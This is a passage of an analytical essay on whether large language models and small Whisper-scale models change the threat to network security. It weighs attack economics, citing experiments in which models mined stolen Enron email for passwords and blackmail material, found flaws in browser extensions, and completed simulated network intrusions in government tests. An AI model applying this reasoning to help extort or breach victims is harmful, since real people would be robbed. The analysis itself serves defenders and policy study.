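# Do large language models and Whisper-scale models materially change the threat to network security?

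## The question, the attackers and the two sizes of model

Network security means keeping intruders out of connected computers and limiting what they can do if they get in. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, security researchers, companies and governments have disagreed about how much artificial intelligence helps intruders. Some think large models are too slow and expensive to be worth using in attacks. Others think the models let people with little training attack organisations that nobody would have bothered to attack before.

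The question covers two sizes of model. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, write text and computer code and can operate other software. Whisper-scale models are much smaller, about the size of Whisper, the speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022. They do narrower jobs and run on an ordinary laptop. The two sizes differ enough in cost and ability that an answer for one may not hold for the other.

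### What happens in an intrusion

An intruder has to find a target, get in, spread from the first computer to others, and then take or damage something. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017 and who writes as MalwareTech, describes the usual course of a ransomware attack in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). The attackers start with one employee's computer or one account. They then look for an administrator's password, because an administrator's account lets them encrypt the whole network instead of a single machine and so demand a larger ransom.

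Attackers often get in by finding a vulnerability, a weakness in a system, and running an exploit, code that makes use of the weakness. If the software's maker has no fix for it yet, the exploit is a "zero-day". Attackers can also log in with a stolen password or trick somebody into letting them in, most often with a fraudulent message (phishing). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches up to November 2025. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, at 31%, compared with 16% for phishing and 13% for credential abuse. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those already under attack, and the median fix took 43 days.

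Defenders often divide an intrusion more finely. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) counted seven stages: researching the target, building the malicious file, delivering it, triggering the exploit, installing a way back in, opening a channel for remote control, and acting on the original goal. (This is Eric Hutchins of the defence company Lockheed Martin, not Marcus Hutchins.) They called the sequence a kill chain because the attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender who blocks any one stops that attempt. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a list of fourteen attacker goals that runs from reconnaissance to "impact", meaning damage.

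Because an attack is a chain of stages, the old saying that an attacker needs to be lucky only once does not always hold. Garg and Dev, in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, accept it for a company where one careless click can release ransomware. But where a company verifies everyone who asks for access, the attacker must get lucky several times in a row and the defender only once. So a model that does a single stage very well helps an attacker only if that stage was the one holding the attacker back.

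Some stages of an attack have been automated for decades. MalwareTech points to SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program from 2003 that doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, and to the automated break-in attempts that constantly reach any computer on the internet. Human operators still do most of the work of spreading inside a company's network and gaining higher privileges. If models automate anything that older software hasn't, these stages are likely candidates.

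### Who attacks

Security analysts call anyone who attacks computer systems a threat actor. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) sorts threat actors mostly by motive: states pursue geopolitical aims, criminals want money, hacktivists have a cause, thrill-seekers want satisfaction, and insiders usually have a grudge. Skill and resources are more useful than motive for judging what a model adds, and a rough division into novices, criminal groups and states is enough.

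Novices run tools that other people wrote. Many hacktivists and thrill-seekers are novices, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that their attacks often do no lasting harm beyond embarrassment, although some have caused physical and financial damage.

Criminal groups account for most breaches. Organised crime made up 87% of the outside attackers in Verizon's data and state-affiliated groups 15%, with some overlap, according to Positive Technologies' summary, *Verizon DBIR 2026*. Criminal groups vary widely in skill, but they don't need to do everything themselves. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the growth of ransomware partly to specialisation, with crews doing one part of the job and selling it to others. A would-be extortionist can buy malicious software, phishing messages or ready-made access to a company's network.

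States have staff, money and time to plan. Analysts call the most capable states, and a few very proficient criminal gangs, advanced persistent threats. These groups don't always use advanced methods, since ordinary tools often work and make it harder to tell who was responsible. Their share of the threat depends heavily on the victim. Verizon found an espionage motive in 71% of breaches at utilities and in 3% of those at financial firms.

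Uplift is what a person can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. Novices lack skill, criminal groups lack skilled labour, and states lack little, so one would expect uplift to differ between them. Experts disagree on how. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, thought that the models of that time would give states no significant uplift, because states already have the resources they need. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published the same month, judged that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit in advanced operations, and that novices would gain "from a low base". The two judgements are compatible if Carlini and colleagues meant off-the-shelf models and the NCSC, as its assessment suggests, meant states that train or adapt their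 own.

### Large language models, rented and downloaded

A large language model is a program that predicts text. A developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its predictions are good. Large models have billions to trillions of parameters, and the count largely determines how much memory a model needs. In a common format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a trillion parameters take two terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's working memory.

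Inference means running a model after it has been trained. The model reads and writes in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token. A chatbot produces one answer and stops, while an AI agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program, and other software carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. This lets agents take on long tasks, but each step uses more tokens, so the cost grows as the task goes on.

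An attacker can use a large model through a company's service, as most people do, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may copy. The company runs its model on its own machines, so it can train the model to refuse some requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that anyone who downloads a model can modify it with little outside oversight, and that storing each parameter less precisely has shrunk some capable models enough to run on consumer devices.

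Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, goes further in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), saying that smaller open models, especially in groups, are already as good as the leading companies' best. That looks too strong. Researchers who spoke to Axios the same month for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described open-weight models as approaching the leading ones in attack ability. One of them, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, said that hackers still mostly use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require more expertise and computing power.

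### Whisper as a measure of size

Whisper turns recorded speech into text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Many of the transcripts were imperfect, but they expected the quantity and variety of the data to make up for that. The approach worked well enough that *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, calls Whisper its most prominent example. Whisper copes with background noise and unfamiliar accents, and it works on new recordings without further training.

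OpenAI published the Whisper models and the code for running them. They come in five sizes, with 39 million, 74 million, 244 million, 769 million and 1.55 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest needs about 80 megabytes and the largest about 3 gigabytes, plus the memory the program uses while running. A laptop can run them. The user pays no fee per token, and no company sees the input or output.

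"Whisper-scale" here means any model with tens of millions to about 1.5 billion parameters, whatever its job. Speech recognition, which could make stolen recordings searchable, is only one possible use. The upper limit is somewhat arbitrary. Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* discusses a finding that a model with 3.6 billion parameters, inside well-designed software, could detect the same exploit as Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. That model is more than twice the size of the largest Whisper model but still tiny compared with the leading models. Results from models of this size shouldn't count as evidence about Whisper-scale models without further argument.

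### The two positions

Sceptics argue that a large model is a poor purchase for an attacker who already has good alternatives. MalwareTech makes this case most forcefully, arguing that language models are slow next to ordinary programs, and that the criminal market sells finished products that work better than what an attacker could build with a model, usually for less. Even the human-operated part of a ransomware attack is so predictable on most networks that a simple script could probably handle it, and attackers haven't written the script because they are already succeeding without one. Compare the Cloud adds that attackers face the same model prices as everyone else, which makes it hard to believe that anyone would casually turn a leading model on the entire internet. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that criminals are experimenting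 with AI tools without getting real benefits.

On the other side, the worry is mostly about people who are not competent attackers today. Schneier on Security argues that breaking into computers used to take skill, and that acquiring the skill usually brought a person into a profession with rules and norms. Ready-made hacking tools began to separate the ability from the skill, and AI is separating them further. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) officially stated that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. Carlini and colleagues make an economic version of the argument. Attackers have had to choose between depth (a lot of effort on one rich target) and breadth (the same crude attack on millions of people). A model that can read each victim's files and adapt to them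 might offer both.

The disagreement is narrower than it seems. MalwareTech says that most attackers are not adopting these models "at least not yet", and Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2025 that some of their attacks cost too much to use widely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the attacks cost and when attackers might adopt the models. Some of it is about which attackers to compare. A professional gang with trusted suppliers may gain little from a model that would transform what a bored teenager can do. But the teenager can buy from the same suppliers, and a fair estimate of uplift has to allow for that.

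### What would count as a material change

Evidence of a material change has to show a difference between what attackers do with AI and what the same attackers could have done with older software, hired help and bought services. Their use of AI is not enough by itself, since people take up new tools for all sorts of reasons. We can look for this difference in six places.

- More attackers. Garg and Dev expect AI to draw more people into cybercrime by lowering the expertise it takes. An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay objected that if a network's defences stop one unskilled attacker, they stop all of them. That is too neat, because the newcomers will try different things, but it's a good reason to count successful attackers and not just attempts.

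- More targets worth attacking. An attack pays when the profit per victim, times the number of victims, exceeds the cost of preparing it. Carlini and colleagues observe that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. Cheaper preparation could end that protection.

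- Lower cost per target. The figure to compare is the cost of a successful intrusion, including failed attempts and the time of whoever supervises the model, against the price of hiring a person or a service to do the same.

- Greater speed. MalwareTech cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure of 29 minutes, on average, for a criminal intruder in 2025 to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average had been falling since before ChatGPT existed, so a further fall wouldn't by itself implicate AI. Speed can also change while methods stay the same. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank, describes attackers scanning for a new vulnerability within minutes of its announcement, an old tactic that now leaves defenders much less time.

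- New kinds of attack. This is the hardest test to pass, and the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods up to 2027 rather than create new ones. Verizon's data fit that so far: fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. A threat can grow a great deal without passing this test, as ransomware did.

- More harm after defenders respond. Defenders have the same models, and Garg and Dev predict that AI will help most whichever side is now at a disadvantage. More attacks need not mean proportionally more harm, either. Ransomware figured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 44% the year before, yet 69% of the victims didn't pay, and the median payment slipped from $150,000 to $139,875.

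## When a model pays for an attacker

Criminals who attack networks for money have to earn back what they spend, so whether a large model is too expensive depends on what a victim is worth to them as well as on the price of tokens. The same model can be profitable against only some kinds of victims.

### What an attack is worth

Carlini and colleagues put the test of whether an attack pays into a formula:

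value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit

The formula is meant for a capable criminal group, the sort that already writes ransomware or runs big phishing campaigns. Such a group can use the best models available but is short of money and staff time, which the formula treats as interchangeable. The formula doesn't fit a spy agency, which may be willing to lose money on an operation.

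"Profit per exploit" means what remains after the attacker's spending on that victim. Separating the income from the spending makes it easier to see where a model could help. Let r be the money an average victim brings in, c the cost of dealing with that victim, n the number of victims and F the cost of preparation. Then

value = n × (r − c) − F

and the attack breaks even at n = F ÷ (r − c). If preparation costs $1,000 and each victim leaves a profit of 25 cents, the attacker needs 4,000 victims.

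Attackers focus on popular software because understanding a program well enough to find a flaw takes about as long whether it has a thousand users or a million.

The cost of tailoring an attack to each victim pushes attackers towards treating everyone the same. Suppose an attacker controls 100,000 computers, and a crude, automatic attack collects an average of $2 from each owner. That makes $200,000, before preparation costs. Spending half an hour reading each owner's files might raise the average to $6, because the attacker could find what that person would pay most to protect. At $15 an hour, though, the reading costs $7.50 per victim, and the attacker loses $150,000. If a model did the same reading for 50 cents per victim, the attacker would make $550,000. (These figures are invented, but the structure is the one Carlini and colleagues describe.) With human readers, tailoring is profitable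 only for victims who are known to be rich, so attackers have had to choose between tailoring attacks to a few people and running a crude attack on many. A cheap enough model lets them tailor attacks to many people.

### The older economics of scale

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research worked out much of this in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), which distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from attacks that take some effort for each user. Mass phishing is scalable. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million messages costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on his talk.

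An attacker who works on people one at a time reaches far fewer of them, so the people chosen have to be worth far more than average. Herley argued that this works only if value is concentrated and visible from outside. Wealth is concentrated, and by his figures fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The targeted attacker should therefore ignore nearly everybody, which helps explain why so many people with terrible security habits come to no harm.

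In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley point out that knowing the name of somebody's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. An attack has to be profitable on average over everyone the attacker tries, and many attacks that work well on one person are not. In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley concluded that attackers need either costs that scale or an efficient way of finding the worthwhile targets in a large population.

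Language models help attackers with both of these needs, because they reduce the effort per victim and can sort through stolen files to find the victims worth more effort. Unlike with mass email, though, the attacker has to pay for tokens for every victim whose files the model reads, so in Herley's terms the attack still takes effort for each user, only much less. Whether that effort is low enough for the attack to be profitable has to be measured.

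### Half a million emails

Carlini and colleagues measured this with half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails stood in for the files on computers that an attacker already controls. The researchers compared an established tool for spotting sensitive data with the cheapest suitable models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

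The older tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, though almost a third of its hits were wrong. A model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer than one hit in twenty wrong. The attacker therefore pays at least forty times as much for twice as many passwords, but each extra password costs only roughly 20 to 33 cents. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even a little higher, at 40 cents a password or $4.48 a credit card number. They assumed that somebody weeds out the false hits for free, which favors the older tool because it produces more of them.

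The model costs 40 to 67 cents per person across 150 employees. It would find fewer passwords today, since people email them to each other less than they did in 2002. But the models handled other languages better than the older tool did. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents into ten languages, the older tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total, while the model's results varied by about 6%. Without the model, an attacker with victims in several countries would have to write separate rules for each language and each country's identity numbers, so the model also saves preparation.

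Finding blackmail material was much harder because it required understanding a person's whole correspondence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, inferred from one employee's messages that he was having an affair with a colleague. No other model the researchers tried did this reliably, and running Claude on the entire collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If that means $3,000 to $6,000, it is $20 to $40 per employee. This is probably less than a human would charge to read more than 3,000 emails, but it is more than an attacker would earn from most people's secrets.

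A search that costs little per image can still waste money if there is very little to find. In another test, the researchers had a model look through a million random images from the web for sensitive financial documents, at about a cent per image. They ended up with 12 genuine ones, so each cost over $800. An image from a victim's own phone is much more likely to matter than a random one from the web.

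Carlini and colleagues base their argument mostly on falling prices. GPT-4o-mini found passwords better than the original GPT-4 did at launch, for less than a hundredth of the price. If the price of reading a whole mailbox fell by the same factor, it would drop from $20–$40 per person to $0.20–$0.40, and an attacker would no longer need to know in advance whose mail is worth reading.

### Two hundred browser extensions

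The researchers used the emails to test how much a model can earn from victims the attacker already has. To test the cost of finding new victims, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. They chose the extensions at random from those with fewer than 1,000 users and little enough code for a model to read in one go. The search cost $270 in total, and the model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, 3 severe and 16 of medium severity.

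That comes to $1.35 per extension, $5 per warning, $14.21 per confirmed flaw and $90 per severe flaw. Carlini and colleagues described the cost as prohibitive, although $90 seems very cheap for a severe flaw that nobody had noticed. They pointed out that companies with millions of users pay outsiders an average bounty of $501 for reporting this class of flaw, and considered it highly unlikely that flaws in such obscure programs could be profitable.

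The bounty comparison is weak evidence on its own. $501 is more than $90, and a bounty is what an honest finder receives, not what a criminal could steal. Two other features of the experiment are stronger evidence.

One cost is the labor of checking the model's warnings. The researchers first asked the model to build a working demonstration of each flaw, but it couldn't, partly because this often required setting up accounts or taking other steps in the real world. People therefore had to examine all 54 warnings, 35 of which were false. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates the costs of criminal groups, assumes that a Russian security expert earns about $30,000 a year, or roughly $15 an hour. If each check takes an hour (a guess, and perhaps a generous one), checking at that wage adds $810, three times the cost of the model. This brings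 the total to $1,080, or $57 per confirmed flaw and $360 per severe one.

The other is the number of users. Three extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each have fewer than 3,000 in total. To recover $1,080, the attacker has to make at least 36 cents per user, or $3.60 per victim if the attack works on one user in ten. The $1,080 doesn't include the cost of building the exploits or delivering them to victims.

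The judgement therefore looks right for an average extension in 2025, but only narrowly. A few dollars per victim isn't much to a competent thief. Carlini and colleagues expected the cost of false alarms to fall to nearly nothing once models could test their own findings.

A year later this had happened for at least one kind of software. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws in packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into web software, and confirms them by automatically producing working exploits. The model cost 8.9 cents per package on average and 5 cents per working exploit. On its face, the cost per exploit is nearly 300 times lower than the $14.21 for each confirmed flaw in the extensions.

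The comparison is unfair, though, because the packages appear to have had far more flaws than the extensions. The two averages imply almost 1.8 working exploits per package tested, whereas the extensions had fewer than one confirmed flaw per ten extensions. If flaws had been as rare in the packages, each confirmed flaw would have cost about 94 cents. That is still fifteen times cheaper than for the extensions, and nobody had to check anything by hand.

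A working exploit for a component is also far from enough for an intrusion. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a bug, a demonstration of the bug and a dependable exploit chain are different products with different prices. An exploit chain combines flaws and techniques to get somebody into a real system under real conditions, and public reports put the price of the best ones for phones and browsers in the millions of dollars. Models reduce the work of reading unfamiliar code and trying out ideas, but it doesn't follow that the finished chain will soon cost no more than the tokens. The gap between the products is probably smallest for the obscure programs that interest Carlini and colleagues, since those programs have fewer defences.

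### Counting the failures

The price of a single attempt is misleading when most attempts fail. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, an attacker who keeps trying needs 1/s attempts on average. The expected cost per success is

(cost per attempt ÷ success rate) + share of fixed costs

where the fixed costs are things like equipment, software and training, spread over all the successes they help to produce. The cost per attempt should include the time of anyone who supervises the model.

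*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes an experiment by the researcher Sean Heelan. (Penetration testing means attacking a network with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.) Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux operating system, and it found a serious unknown flaw in 8 of the runs, or once every 12.5 runs on average. Somebody also had to tell the 8 good answers from the other 92.

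Carlini and colleagues play down this kind of unreliability. They argue that if 10% of exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses 10% of the value and carries on. This is correct only if nobody has to check the output and failed attempts don't make later ones less likely to succeed.

### What capable models cost in 2026

The best public figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, which only their developers can run. The closed models were mainly versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

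AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, while eight required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

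The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, in runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a cheaper and less capable Claude model. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used few networks. Overall, it estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

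The models differed much more in price than in ability. A full run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared the price per task in pairs of models, using only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later and was about 45 times cheaper.

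AISI based the $1.19 on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, and it warns that real costs may vary. Codersera's *Kimi K2.6 vs DeepSeek V4* (2026), a comparison for programmers, gives DeepSeek's standard price in May 2026 as 43.5 cents per million tokens read and 87 cents per million written. At those rates, 100 million tokens would cost at least $43.50. The $1.19 presumably reflects discounts for text that the model has already processed, which makes up most of the text in a long agent run. An attacker whose supplier gave no such discount would lose most of the price advantage.

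Open-weight models are not always cheaper, either. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, on seven general tests. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Comparing DeepSeek only with Anthropic's expensive models therefore exaggerates the saving.

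### Cheap runs and cheap successes

AISI's prices per task cover only tasks that both models always solved. They exclude harder tasks, where the cheaper model may fail. DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs on the simulated network cost almost nothing, but it stalled well short of the end, so it has no cost per success there.

AISI and CAISI tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same network in July 2026. As they reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed 6 and 7 out of 10. To match a model that succeeds seven times as often, Kimi K3 would have to cost a seventh as much per run. It may well not have. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* expected it to be much more expensive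 than other open models. (Ten attempts is also a very small sample. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.)

By December an open-weight model performed about as well as a leading closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new simulated networks with better security than the old one. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on the easiest network Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, and that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42.

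Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that a successful run, in which the model breaks into a small company, costs $42 on average. That average leaves out the failed runs. Once those are included, a success costs $140 if failed runs cost the same as successful ones. They may well cost more, because a model that is stuck can keep using tokens until it reaches the limit.

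Even $140 leaves out the cost of the first foothold, because the long runs on AISI's July network began with the attacker already inside. A failed run in the tests also didn't affect the next one, whereas a real intruder who sets off an alarm may lose the foothold and have to buy or find another. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming a foothold costs $1,000 and every attempt uses one up.

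| Example | Cost per run | Success rate | Model cost per success | Cost per success with a $1,000 foothold per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, reliable model | $85 | 7 in 10 | $121 | $1,550 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $42 | 3 in 10 | $140 | $3,473 |
| Very cheap, unreliable model | $1.19 | 1 in 100 | $119 | $100,119 |

Only the middle row uses a price and a success rate from the same tests. The top row combines the price of an Opus run with the best success rate on the older network, and the 1 in 100 in the bottom row is invented. If failures cost nothing, the three models cost nearly the same per success, and an attacker could reasonably run the cheapest one repeatedly. If each failure wastes a foothold, reliability matters far more than a low price. The $1,000 figure is arbitrary, but any substantial cost of failure has the same effect.

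The gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to how quickly good models become cheap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, November 2026) put it at 6 to 7 months on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. The best closed models have improved since then, and the NCSC expects their current abilities to reach open-weight models in 2027. So an attacker who can't afford the leading models, or can't get access to them, has to wait months rather than years.

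### What the price list leaves out

Prices per token don't include the cost of people's time. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) shows how much that cost can matter, though for defenders rather than attackers. It models the costs and benefits of using language models in security operations centres, where analysts investigate warnings of possible attacks, and includes the time analysts spend checking the model's output. With current models and prices, most of the arrangements it examined lost money. Whether an arrangement made money depended mainly on how far the model could work alone, provided that its answers were accurate enough to trust.

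Attackers can tolerate more mistakes than a hospital's security team can, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But they still have to check the model's output, and for the browser extensions that checking probably cost more than the model. Novices who can't tell a real flaw from a false one can't do the checking at all. Automatic confirmation, like that used on the Node.js packages, would help them more than a further fall in token prices.

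An established gang already has larger expenses than these. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that a criminal group spends at least $100,000 a month on staff, servers, tools and access, which would plausibly cover a team of ten. A hundred successes a month at $140 each would add 14% to that minimum. The gang would recover this cost if the model replaced a few of its people. Happe and Cito mention an earlier experiment on a realistic company network in which the models' costs compared well with those of human testers, although the results varied between runs.

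Hardware matters mainly to attackers who want to run a model privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Its predecessor was nearly as big, and the security company Irregular notes in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it used only 104 billion of its parameters at a time. This saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rented Nvidia data-centre chips and used a version of that model that takes one byte per parameter. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 3 terabytes. An H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the attacker would need at least 22 of them to hold the model.

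Hardly any criminal will buy such a machine, and renting one is expensive unless it is busy most of the time. Companies that host open-weight models can charge low prices because many customers share the same chips. But attackers who use those companies are again subject to oversight, so it is difficult for them to get the low price without any oversight.

Fixed costs matter less to an attacker if someone else bears them and sells the result. In a 2024 position paper that presents no data, Garg and Dev argue that crime relying on a chain of suppliers is only as reliable as the worst supplier, so groups have a motive to do more of the work themselves. They add that language models make this easier by reducing the expertise each job takes. They expect a few large organisations to build complete AI-based services and most other groups to become their customers. A small gang or a novice would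 then pay only a share of the setup cost, through the price of the service.

Attackers can also use stolen accounts or resold access, which leaves the legitimate customer or the provider with the bill for the tokens. Data Governance Signal lists a Google report from November 2026 on attackers using stolen credentials for language models. This weakens the argument that attackers face the same prices as everyone else. The models still aren't free, because the thief has to get access and may lose it halfway through a job. But an attacker who isn't paying for tokens has little reason to care whether a run costs $1 or $85.

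### How much of "too costly" survives

The cost of a model matters very little in attacks on companies. The median ransom payment in Verizon's data was $139,875, and 31% of victims paid. Treating the median as an average gives about $43,000 per victim, which is probably low because a few enormous ransoms would raise the true average. By comparison, $140 for the model is trivial, and even the $3,473 in the table is only 8%. An attacker who decides against using a model on a company will have reasons other than cost, such as the risk of being noticed or having a better option.

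Attackers often have a better option than a model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* puts the price of a bought exploit at $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is, but many tools for using well-known flaws are free. In 2013 a criminal could rent a popular exploit kit for $1,500 a year. A free program that does the same job faster is a better choice than even a cheap model, so this part of MalwareTech's case holds whatever happens to the price of tokens. It applies to common software with known flaws, but there is usually no exploit to buy for a program with 800 users.

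Ransomware suppliers are a more tempting cost to cut. They take about 20% of each ransom, or around $28,000 of the median payment. A gang that could replace its supplier with a model would save two hundred times what the model costs. But the gang is also paying for the supplier's experience in handling victims and payments, which cheaper tokens don't provide.

The cost objection is strongest for ordinary people and obscure software, the victims that Carlini and colleagues worry about. An attacker who expects to get $5 from someone won't spend $30 to have a model read their mailbox, but might spend 30 cents. In the 2025 experiments, the attacks cost more than they would have earned, some only slightly more. The price of a given level of ability has since fallen by more than those attacks needed to become profitable, at least in the cases AISI measured. The 2025 verdict is therefore out of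 date as a general rule, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiments at 2026 prices, and the cost of reaching victims and collecting their money hasn't fallen with the cost of reading their files.

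## Why large models are awkward to use inside a network

An attacker who can afford a large model may still find it hard to use inside a victim's network. The victim's computer may be too small to hold it, and a model running elsewhere may respond too slowly, or its provider may notice the abuse and cut off access. Models also make mistakes, which can matter more inside somebody else's network than in a mass mailing. These difficulties affect different attacks, although sceptics tend to group them together as "unwieldy", and an attacker can avoid several of them by keeping the model outside the network.

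### Size

At two bytes per parameter, the largest Whisper model takes up 3.1 gigabytes and a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the Whisper model would take 25 seconds to copy and the larger model almost four and a half hours. Few victims would have a computer that could run the larger model. Storing the parameters less precisely doesn't help enough, because a trillion parameters still take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each.

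Much smaller models are still too big for many victims' machines. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at New York University, of ransomware that has a language model write its attack code while it runs. The program on the victim's machine took up about 10 megabytes. The two open-weight models tested, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, took up 14 and 65 gigabytes, even though both were already stored at less than a byte per parameter. The test victims (a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller) had 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory each, so the researchers ran the models on a separate machine with two data-centre graphics chips.

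Real attackers also seem to avoid running their own models on victims' computers. *AI Malware*, by the cyber threat-tracking company Recorded Future, found no confirmed case of malicious software that brought its own model and ran it there. Most of the examples called a remote model. Malicious software could also use a model that the victim has already installed, but *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker can't control which one will be there.

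### Speed

Networks carry data in small units called packets. On a busy link of 10 gigabits per second, with packets of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), a new packet arrives every

8,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 seconds = 0.8 microseconds

In one run of the New York prototype, the larger model took about 12 seconds to pick out the files worth attacking. At 1.25 million packets a second, about 15 million packets would pass in that time. A model that answered in a tenth of a second would still fall 125,000 packets behind.

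The amount of text is no more help, because it is small compared with what a network can carry. At about four characters per token, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for an attack on an entire simulated network come to 400 megabytes, which a 10-gigabit link at full speed carries in a third of a second.

A large model can't inspect or alter traffic packet by packet. Attackers rarely need it to, because ordinary programs already do this well and a model can prepare material for them in advance. Carlini and colleagues considered an attacker who can already intercept traffic on a local network and uses a model to imitate the login pages of devices on that network. The model has to make each page only once, however many packets the attacker intercepts.

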